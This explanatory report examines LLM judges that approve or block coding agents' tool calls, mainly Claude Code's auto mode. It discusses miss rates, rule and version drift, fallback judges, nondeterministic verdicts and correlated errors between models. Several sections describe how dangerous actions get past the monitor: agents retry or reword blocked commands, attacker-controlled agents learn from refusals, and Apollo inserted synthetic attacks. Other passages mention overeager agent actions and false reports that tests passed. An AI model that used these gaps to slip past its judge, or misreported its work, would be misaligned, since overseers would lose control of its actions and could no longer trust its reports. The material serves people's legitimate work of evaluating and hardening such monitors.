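Anthropic didn't name the judge's model when it published its August tests. Sonnet 5 was available by mid-July, so the 89% block rate from the tester study could have come from either Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5. A customer who pins one of these models can't tell whether the result applies to that model.

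### The same model under different rules

Someone who used Sonnet 4.6 for all their work would have had the same judge in March and September, unless Anthropic had configured another on its servers. But the rules changed between those months. In March, they required the judge to block an agent from pushing a finished fix straight to the project's main branch, because this bypasses review by colleagues. By September, they allowed it by default, so the same model would probably have blocked the push in March and approved it in September.

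Anthropic gives the Claude Code version that introduced each rule change, but not the date. Other announcements help to date the versions. Version 2.1.205 was the latest on 17 July, according to Anthropic, and Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, requires version 2.1.257.

| Version | Date | Change to the default rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.198 | By 17 July | Block deletions in shared temporary folders that select files by a pattern instead of by name |
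| 2.1.203 | By 17 July | Allow routine pushes to the main branch |
| 2.1.211 | After 17 July | Allow pushes to almost any branch of the project, but check on every branch for changes that would leak secrets when they run |
| 2.1.257 | By 1 September | Block requests for the credentials of the cloud machine the agent runs on |

Anthropic loosened some rules and tightened others, which can change the correct labels in a test set. In March, a direct push to the main branch counted as a dangerous action, so allowing it was a mistake. Under the September rules, blocking the same routine push is a false alarm. Anyone who reuses old test cases therefore has to check the labels against the current rules first.

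Anthropic also changed which calls reach the judge. Claude Code treats some folders as critical paths, including the user's home folder, the folder the agent is working in and the root folder, which contains everything else on the disk. In September, the judge decided whether a command could delete one of these folders. By November, it no longer did so by default, although Sonnet 5 was the default judge on both dates.

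In a terminal, Claude Code now asks the user about such a deletion and denies it if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. Outside a terminal, it denies them without asking. Anthropic introduced the time limit and the automatic denials in version 2.1.281, and users can change a setting to let the judge make these decisions again.

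This change seems sensible because a fixed check doesn't depend on how a model interprets the conversation. But the check can miss some commands, and those get no special treatment.

Taking such cases away from the judge can also make it look worse. Suppose 10 of the 100 dangerous calls it reviews are critical-path deletions. If it catches all 10 deletions and 73 of the other 90 calls, its recall is 83%. Once Claude Code handles the deletions separately, the judge's recall falls to 73 out of 90, or 81%, but the product is as safe as before, provided that nobody approves one of the deletions by mistake.

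Customers can freeze some of the rules. Each editable list can contain the marker `$defaults`, which inserts Anthropic's current rules and picks up any changes in later releases. A customer can freeze a list by copying the rules into it and leaving out the marker. The text then stays the same until someone edits it, so the list misses later improvements, such as the rule about cloud credentials. Leaving out the marker without copying the rules removes Anthropic's protections from that list.

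Users may freeze a list unintentionally through Claude Code's `/auto-mode-setup` command, which drafts a description of their trusted infrastructure. If a user accepts the draft, Claude Code saves it with the built-in entries written out and without `$defaults`, so later changes to those entries don't reach that user.

Even if a team freezes the rules, each version of Claude Code can change the code that decides which calls reach the judge. Pinning Sonnet 4.6 in November therefore doesn't restore the judge that Anthropic tested in March. A team that wants to know later what produced a verdict should record the model, the version of Claude Code and whether the server reviewed the call. It should also save the rules in force, which `claude auto-mode config` prints, and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that both the acting model and the judge read.

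### Testing a new judge on the same cases

The best way to see the effect of changing the judge is to test the old and new judges on the same labelled cases and compare their decisions on each one. Their overall miss rates show whether the new judge does better on average, but not which dangerous actions it allows that the old one blocked.

Apollo Research tested a judge before and after changes to it during a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, in three sets of cases covering broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and kept a separate set to itself. Apollo repeated the test after Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more context. The same method works when the judge's model is replaced.

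On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened judge caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Applied to 1,000 attacks, with an initial miss rate of 12%, these proportions would look like this:

| | New judge catches | New judge misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
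| Old judge caught | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Old judge missed | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The new judge recovers 60 of the 120 attacks that the old judge missed and loses 18 of the 880 that it caught, which leaves 78 misses, or 7.8%. This is slightly above the reported 7%. The two figures can differ because the recovery and loss rates are rounded and come only from the attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, while the 7% also includes the attacks that Apollo had shared.

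Of the new judge's 78 misses, 18 are cases the old judge caught. A team should read those 18 cases before it switches. If they include the deletion of a production database, and most of the 60 recovered cases are minor, the old judge may still be the better choice.

Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected harmless calls in Apollo's test. A complete comparison would include those calls, because a judge can catch many calls it previously missed just by blocking more often.

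Only the cases where the two judges disagree can show which one is better. If the judges were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour the old judge as the new one, like a fair coin toss. The two-sided p-value from the exact version of McNemar's test is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

The set of 52 overeager actions from March is too small to compare judges reliably. The March judge missed nine of them. Suppose a new judge caught five of those nine but missed one that the March judge had caught. It would miss five in total, and the miss rate would fall from 17% to 10%, but the two judges would disagree on only six actions. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either judge, and 14 of the 64 possible outcomes would be at least as uneven as five to one, so p = 14/64,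 or about 0.22.

If the new judge got one case wrong that the old judge got right, it would have to catch eight of the old judge's nine misses to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 52 cases could therefore confirm only a nearly complete fix. They also couldn't show that a new judge was as good as the old one, because a decline of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

In the illustration with 1,000 attacks, the disagreements split 60 to 18 in favour of the new judge, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only a few times in a million. The estimated improvement is 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 5.9. If the true rates of recovery and loss were similar, a team would need about 350 labelled dangerous cases for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. With 52 cases, it would expect only about four disagreements, and even if all four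 favoured the new judge, the p-value would be 0.125.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same case from one run to the next, which the comparison above doesn't account for. In a second run, some of the 18 apparent losses might disappear, and other catches might become misses. A team can measure this variation by first running the old judge twice on the same cases. If those two runs differ on 30 cases, then some of the 78 disagreements between the old judge and the new one may also come from variation between runs, not from the change of judge. Anthropic doesn't say how many times Apollo ran each attack.

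The judges also need identical input. If a team runs the whole agent once with each judge, the acting model may propose different commands the second time, and the team can then no longer match the verdicts case by case. A better method is to save the input the judge received for each original verdict and submit it unchanged to both judges.

### How long a named judge remains available

A team that has tested a judge and named it in its settings may still have to replace it within a year. In early December, Anthropic gave the earliest retirement dates as 30 June 2027 for Sonnet 5 and 28 September 2027 for Sonnet 5.5. The earliest date for Sonnet 4.6 was more than four months before the one for Sonnet 5.

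These are the earliest retirement dates, and a model may stay in service longer. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was still in service in December, although its earliest date had passed in mid-October. But when Anthropic does decide to retire a model, customers may get only the promised 60 days' notice. Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027.

Sixty days is not much time to collect test cases. If one in a thousand reviewed calls is dangerous, a team would have to check about 350,000 calls to find 350 dangerous ones. It could use synthetic attacks instead, as Apollo did, but those may differ from its own agents' mistakes. A team that wants to test on real cases should start saving and labelling them long before it gets a retirement notice. Anthropic recommends a successor for each retired model, but the recommendation is for general use, so the successor may still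 be a poor judge.

Customers who get their models from another company also have to check that company's schedule, because the same model can be withdrawn at different times for different customers. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates, and so does Google for the models it operates itself. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the last day for Sonnet 5 on the German IT company's model service, seven months before Anthropic's earliest retirement date. When GitHub dropped Sonnet 4.6 from Copilot, it made an exception for individual subscribers on annual plans.

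OpenAI's notice periods of three to six months do little to help Auto-review users, who can't tell from the name `codex-auto-review` which model's retirement date to look up. OpenAI can switch the alias to another model before retiring the old one, so users may never see an error.

### When no verdict comes back

A judge can fail to give a verdict even when its model is still available. Claude Code retries temporary failures, up to ten times according to Anthropic. If there is still no usable verdict, Claude Code usually blocks the action.

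In May, Anthropic's *Error reference* listed three causes: the judge's model could be overloaded, its answer could be unreadable, or the conversation could be too long for it to read. In the last case, Claude Code asked the user to decide. If no user was present, it ended the run, because the conversation would only get longer and retrying couldn't help. Sonnet 5 can read up to a million tokens, so users who choose an older judge with a lower limit may run into this problem sooner.

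When a verdict is missing, the agent can still read and search files and edit most files inside the project, because those actions don't need one. An agent that can't run its tests may therefore keep changing the code for some time.

By November, the judge could fail to return a verdict in more ways. A separate safety check can refuse the judge's request. Claude Code then blocks the action without notifying the user, listing the action among the recent blocks, or counting the block towards the limits on repeated blocks. On Amazon Bedrock, an account without access to the judge's model can get the same failure every time until someone grants access.

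Server review can also cause denials. Many companies send their traffic to Anthropic through a gateway, a program that can monitor or filter it. If the gateway cuts off or rewrites the server's response, Claude Code may receive no readable verdict and deny the action. It can also deny an action if one of the user's scripts changed the command after the server reviewed it, because the verdict applied to the original command. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can end the agent's turn.

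Claude Code is less strict about the judge's final review of a subagent, which fails open. If the judge is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the subagent's report anyway, with a note that the main agent should verify the work before acting on it. The risk is limited because the usual checks have already covered each of the subagent's actions and will also cover anything the main agent does as a result. But the main agent may still believe a false report, for example that all the tests passed.

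Claude Code also treats an unavailable model differently from a missing verdict. If Sonnet 5 isn't available from the user's provider, or the employer has excluded it, the session's own model becomes the judge. The same model then proposes the actions and approves them, as could also happen in the March version of Codex. In a session with a Fable model, however, an Opus model is the judge. Even when a judge has been named, Claude Code sometimes ignores it and uses another model, giving the reason only in the debug log.

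It is hard to say how often the judge has been unavailable. TechRadar (2026) described an outage on 23 June that affected all Claude models and disrupted Claude Code. In an outage like that, the acting model is down too, so there are few actions to judge. A failure of the judge's model alone is more troublesome. No such failure appears to be publicly documented, but Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model and has written an error message for an overloaded judge, so one has probably happened at least briefly.

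Anthropic can also switch auto mode off temporarily from its servers. New sessions that would have used auto mode then start with manual approval, and sessions that have already received the instruction keep auto mode off until they end. People then review the tool calls instead of the judge model, with the weaknesses they showed in the August study.

### A stopped agent or an untested judge

Deep Agents, agent software from the company LangChain, handles a missing judge more strictly. Users can choose a judge separately from the acting model. If Deep Agents can't load the chosen judge, for example because the login details are missing, it never uses the acting model instead. According to LangChain, it denies the actions that need review and, after repeated failures, asks the user to decide.

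Deep Agents isn't stricter in every respect, because it doesn't require the judge to be a separate model. The acting model is the judge unless the user chooses another. Deep Agents protects that choice by not letting a project's own settings file select the judge. Otherwise, someone who downloaded an unfamiliar project could end up with a weak judge chosen by its author. LangChain points out that a command-line option or an environment variable can override a saved choice, but the user controls those too.

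Suppose the judge's model is unavailable for an afternoon in which a company's agents would have made 10,000 calls that need review, 10 of them dangerous. If the software denies every call, no dangerous ones get through, but 9,990 harmless ones have to wait. If an untested model takes over, the agents can keep working, but it would let through about two of the dangerous calls at a miss rate of 17%, or five at 50%. The company can't tell in advance which rate is closer to the model's actual one.

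Denying everything is clearly better if one of those calls could wipe a production database. For a hobby project with a recent backup, losing the afternoon may well be worse. Stopping can also cause damage, for example if an agent has moved half the records to a new database and can't move the rest.

People may also react to the denials by turning off the checks, as many Claude Code users did before auto mode became the default. If half of the company's agents continued without a judge that afternoon, about five dangerous calls would get through, the same number as with the weak substitute. Denial is therefore safest where an employer has used Claude Code's managed settings to disable the option to skip all checks.

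LangChain's rule seems better when the user has deliberately named the judge. Someone who names an exact model has usually tested it or wants to examine its verdicts later, and a substitute undermines both. A line in a debug log is a poor warning because most people won't read the log until something has gone wrong. A fallback is easier to defend when the user accepted the default, provided the software tells them about the change.

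A company can avoid most of the dilemma by testing the fallback on the same cases as its main judge. If the main judge misses 7% of dangerous calls and the fallback misses 12%, the company can decide in advance which projects may continue with the fallback and which should stop. In Claude Code, the fallback is usually the session's model, so the company would have to test every model its programmers use and repeat the test whenever they adopt a new one.

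## When the version name stays the same and the behaviour changes

A judge can return every verdict on time and still behave differently from the one a team tested under the same version name. The provider may have changed the model's weights or introduced a server fault, or the product may have changed the request it sends to the model. Even without such changes, rounding in the model's arithmetic can switch a verdict between approve and block.

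### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 by giving both the same questions at a temperature close to zero.

| GPT-4 task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones, accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (a type of whole number) in a range, accuracy | 83.6% | 35.2% |
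| Medical licensing exam, accuracy | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that worked exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |

On the prime number task, the March version reasoned step by step, as the prompt asked. The June version usually gave only an answer, and called almost every number composite. Half of the numbers were composite, so it scored about 50%.

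An early and influential objection was that the model's behaviour had changed but its abilities had not. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the first version of Chen and colleagues' study had tested only primes. It added 500 composites and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither could really tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues later added composites too, and the March version still scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half were even and easy to recognise.

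The objection is stronger for programming. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. With those marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

A judge that understands commands as well as before but now leans towards "allow" will let more dangerous ones through. A small change in output format can matter as much. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it consistently capitalised the first letter. Software that accepted only the lower-case form would have found almost no usable verdicts in June, and if it blocked every call without one, it would have blocked nearly everything.

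Dated versions solve this problem. A customer who had specified the March version would have kept its behaviour for as long as OpenAI offered it, which according to AI as Normal Technology was only a few months. But a dated version can still give different answers to the same questions. When Chen and colleagues ran the older model GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, 2.8% of the answers differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

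### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, some Claude models gave worse answers although their names hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers it had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August it changed how it spread requests across servers, which raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The error had little effect on customers on other platforms, and on Amazon Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%.

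On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured some servers, so they occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Users could see Thai characters in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program. Anthropic reports which models were affected and when, but not what share of requests.

The third fault sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then narrows the choice to the most likely ones. Two parts of this process used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, and this exposed another bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results,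 but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of simultaneous requests. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It doesn't give the share of requests affected by this fault either.

Auto mode didn't exist yet, but a fault like this could seriously affect a judge that answers with one token. If the most likely token is "yes", meaning block, and the software drops it, the next most likely is probably "no", and the action runs. In the two-stage design from March 2026, a wrong "yes" would be less serious, because it only sends the call to the second stage. Stray Thai characters would be safer still, because Claude Code blocks the action when it can't read the verdict.

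Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores on longer tasks barely changed. A model can't recover from a mistake in a one-token verdict, so a test of verdicts might have revealed the third fault sooner. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they could catch a routing error.

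### Changes in the product around the model

In spring 2026, Claude Code users again complained about worse answers, and this time the servers were working properly. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were three changes to the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
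- On 26 March, it began to delete the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code then kept deleting it on every later turn, and the model seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

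None of the three changes affected developers who called the same models directly, so they would not have affected a judge built on Anthropic's programming interface. The behaviour of a judge built into a product also depends on how the product calls the model. Anthropic's account is about the acting model, and it is unclear whether any of the changes affected auto mode's judge.

These changes had also passed Anthropic's tests. The company had tried the short-message instruction internally for several weeks without seeing a decline. It found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to have more of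 its staff use the public version.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

The same request to the same weights can produce different text even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this to the way servers add numbers.

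Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

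A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, which grows when the server is busy. To calculate the scores, the server adds up long lists of numbers. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add up the partial results. The order of the additions therefore depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

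The effect on the scores is tiny and usually makes no difference. But if the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. The rest of the model's answer then follows from that token, so the two answers may differ more as they go on.

Thinking Machines Lab shows that a language model server produces exactly the same result when it receives exactly the same batch again, but the user can't control which other requests are in the batch. The common explanation that results vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order is therefore mostly wrong for language models.

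The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. For example, the new software always cuts a long sum into pieces of the same size, however many requests are waiting. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first rewritten version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary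 software. The company hadn't put much effort into speed, so the slowdown may shrink.

Operators who run their own judge can already use this method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that builds on it for SGLang, a widely used serving program. Results can still differ between machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of graphics processors can also change the answers, especially with models that reason before answering, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

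When a judge answers "allow" or "block" in a single token, the verdict depends only on which of the two has the higher probability. A rounding difference could reverse the verdict if the probabilities are 50.01% and 49.99%, but almost certainly not if they are 99% and 1%. A judge that reasons before answering chooses many more tokens, and many more of those choices are near-ties. Most are probably harmless, like the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, but one could decide whether the judge treats "clean up the PR" as permission.

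### How often verdicts flip

Several studies from 2026 measured how often judges change their verdicts on identical input, mostly on tasks other than approving tool calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges decide which of two answers to a question was better. Each judge compared the same pairs ten times at temperature zero, and the version behind its name didn't change. The flip rate is the chance that two of these runs disagree about a pair.

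On one benchmark, the flip rate was 0.13% for Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Sonnet 4.5. On another, Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7%. Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in auto mode at launch, but its flip rate on tool calls could be quite different from its benchmark rate. Ayyagari used a single cloud platform, which may have returned some stored answers instead of new ones. If so, the true rates would be higher.

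Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the pairs. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which gives the overall disagreement rate of 5%. This fits the idea that verdicts flip on near-ties and rarely on clear cases. The flips also largely cancelled out, and none of the ten models that Gemini compared with a fixed opponent went from winning overall to losing. A judge's miss rate on a large test set can likewise stay almost constant while its verdicts on individual tool calls change.

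A low flip rate doesn't make a judge accurate, since a judge that allowed everything would never flip.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when given the same case again at temperature zero or with a random string added. Higher temperatures make verdicts less stable. In earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one. Newer Claude models don't let customers lower the temperature, so a judge built on one of them may well be less consistent than the results at temperature zero suggest. Even in a clear case, random sampling will produce a verdict with a probability of 1% about once in 100 runs.

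Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce this randomness. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tried this with two small OpenAI models on 29 deliberately close comparisons, at the default temperature of one. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. Running the judge 11 times on every tool call would be slow and expensive, and it wouldn't correct a consistent mistake. If a judge misreads a vague request as consent nine times out of ten, the majority verdict will almost always be wrong.

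*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied a task closer to approving tool calls. The judges read a written policy and a record of an agent's actions, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers ran each case three times without changes to measure the normal variation. They then reworded the policy, using only wordings that three people had confirmed kept its meaning. The new wording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts on top of the normal variation.

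Between 18% and 43% of the observed flips came from such rewordings on cases that human labellers had considered clear. So a case that is clear to people can still be close for a judge, or the judge may give too much weight to the wording. A team can find its judge's close cases by running the judge repeatedly, but it can't reliably identify them by reading them.

### Three attempts at the same action

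This variation affects what happens when an agent retries a blocked action. The earlier figure of 43% for three dangerous attempts applies if each verdict is an independent draw with a 17% chance of "allow". If the judge always repeats its verdict, retrying a blocked action never works, so only 17% of dangerous actions get through. The rate for real judges is somewhere between these two figures.

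The flip rate helps narrow the range for how many dangerous actions get through on repeated attempts. If the judge allows an action with probability p each time, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The judge blocks the first attempt and allows the second with half that probability, p(1 − p). It blocks two attempts and allows the third with probability p(1 − p)², which is no larger than p(1 − p). Averaged over all dangerous actions, a second attempt therefore adds half the flip rate to the miss rate, and a third adds at most the same again. After three identical attempts, the share that gets through is at most the miss rate plus the flip rate.

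For example, out of 100 dangerous actions, a judge might always allow 10, always block 76 and allow each of the other 14 half the time. It would allow 17 on the first attempt, and two runs would disagree on 7. After three attempts, about 22 would have got through, below the limit of 24. If flip rates on dangerous tool calls are similar to those in Ayyagari's study, the true figure for identical attempts is much closer to 17% than to 43%.

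Agents rarely repeat themselves exactly, though. After a denial, an agent may reword the command or split it into steps, which may change the judge's decision. An attacker-controlled agent could also learn from each refusal, which could raise its success rate above 43%.

Models' own refusals vary in a similar way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that their decisions to refuse or answer harmful requests flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one. The median number of tries needed to get an answer was about two, but this excludes requests that the model refused every time, so it applies only to borderline cases.

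### What to record about a verdict

Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" for published tests, which lists the model version, the output format, how software extracts the verdict, the number of repeat runs and the date. To reproduce a single verdict, a team would need to save somewhat more:

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input, after any shortening | The rerun may include a prohibition that the judge never saw |
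| The instructions and rules in force | The new verdict may follow a rule that didn't exist at the time |
| The model version that answered, and whether it was a fallback | The team may test a model that didn't give the verdict |
| The reasoning and sampling settings | A changed default, like the one in March 2026, may go unnoticed |
| The judge's full answer and the rule for extracting the verdict | A formatting error may look like a bad decision |
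| The time, the product version and the cloud platform | The team can't match the verdict to a known fault |
| The serving software and hardware, if the team runs the judge itself | Rounding may differ in the rerun |

If the judge is built into a product, the customer may not have access to all of this, because the product assembles the judge's input. The records also need protection, since users' messages and commands can contain passwords.

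Someone who has kept the judge's weights can reproduce a verdict exactly if the judge runs on the same type of hardware, the serving software gives results that don't depend on the batch, and any random choices use the same seed. Customers of a hosted judge don't know how busy the server was or, usually, which hardware it used, so they can only rerun the case several times. Even ten reruns may not show whether an approval was a fluke, because a judge that approves the action 25% of the time would still block it all ten times in about one in 18 such tests.

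### Testing the judge on a schedule

A team can detect drift by regularly sending the judge a fixed set of test cases and comparing its verdicts with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues recommended continuous monitoring in 2023. The test set needs both dangerous and harmless actions, as the dispute about prime numbers shows.

The team first has to know how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. With 500 cases and a flip rate of 3.6%, two runs of the same judge would differ on about 18 cases, give or take 4. A difference of 20 cases is normal, while 35 would justify investigating. Random flips should go from "allow" to "block" about as often as the other way round, so if 17 out of 18 changes go towards "allow", the judge has probably become more lenient.

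Changed verdicts on clear cases are even stronger evidence that the judge's behaviour has changed. If a judge returned the same verdict in all ten initial runs on 430 of the 500 cases, very few of those 430 verdicts should change later. Six changes among them would be more worrying than twelve among the other 70, where the verdicts already varied between runs.

The tests also need to be frequent. Anthropic's instruction about short messages was in place for only four days in April 2026, and the corrupted output in August 2025 affected the Opus models for about as long. A weekly test could have missed both, so it makes sense to test daily and again after every product update.

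Some faults are too rare for a test of this size to detect. A routing error that affects 0.8% of requests would touch about 4 of the 500 cases and change even fewer verdicts, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. At 16%, it would touch about 80 cases, and the test might detect it. But if follow-up requests keep going to the same server, all the test requests could reach a healthy server while some programmers' requests keep reaching a faulty one. The test should therefore use the same platform and connection as the real calls and spread its requests over the day. The team can also watch the share of real calls that the judge blocks and the number of unreadable verdicts, although a change in either may just reflect different tasks.

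When a test shows drift, the team can look for the cause by sending the saved input directly to the same model version, outside the product. If the model returns the old verdicts, the product has probably changed, as Claude Code did in spring 2026. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be the provider's servers or the model itself. The team can then restore one old setting or line of instructions at a time, testing each change several times so that it doesn't mistake a random change in verdict for the cause.

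## Shared errors: one judge compared with several

A pinned judge keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, even if a team tests it every day and notices every change. A single judge may misread the same situations as the acting model, and everyone who uses that judge gets the same misses.

The first form can make a judge much weaker than its general ability suggests, because many dangerous actions reach the judge only after the agent has failed to see the danger. Suppose an agent misreads 100 of 1,000 vague requests, and the judge would misread 170 of the same 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge misreads about 17 of the agent's 100, so it misses about 17% of the agent's mistakes. If it instead misreads 40 of those 100 and 130 of the other 900, it misses 40% of the agent's mistakes, although it still misreads 170 requests in total.

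Anthropic's 17% already includes some of this effect, because the 52 overeager actions were real mistakes from its staff's sessions. Tests on synthetic actions may leave it out. The overlap between the judge's errors and the acting model's can also change when a team replaces the acting model but keeps the judge.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is misleading, because two good models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, therefore subtracts this chance agreement:

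similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they match no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, changes the formula above in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards an answer therefore counts as close to one that leans 49 to 51. For a plain choice between two verdicts, such as allow and block, CAPA reduces to the same formula.

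They then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since good models resemble good judges, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

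Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. If that holds for tool calls, replacing an old judge with a stronger one could reduce misses but make the remaining ones harder for other models to catch.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer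 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors.

Both studies rely mainly on exam questions with fixed answers, and neither tested verdicts on tool calls. Errors in the answer keys may account for some of the agreement, because strong models that agree on an answer marked wrong are sometimes right. The correlation with capability doesn't show what causes it.

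Kim and colleagues also simulated the second form of dependence, with employers in place of judges. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would get an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would pick the same quarter, and 75% would get none. These percentages aren't error rates, because some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But decisions made with different models varied much less than independent decisions would.

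### Whether judges favour their own family

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues) is the 2026 study most relevant to approving tool calls. In it, ten models rated agents' actions and code patches under different conditions. In one condition, the model saw the action in a new conversation, as something a user had submitted. In the others, it rated the action within its own answer or in its next turn, so the conversation implied that the model had produced the action.

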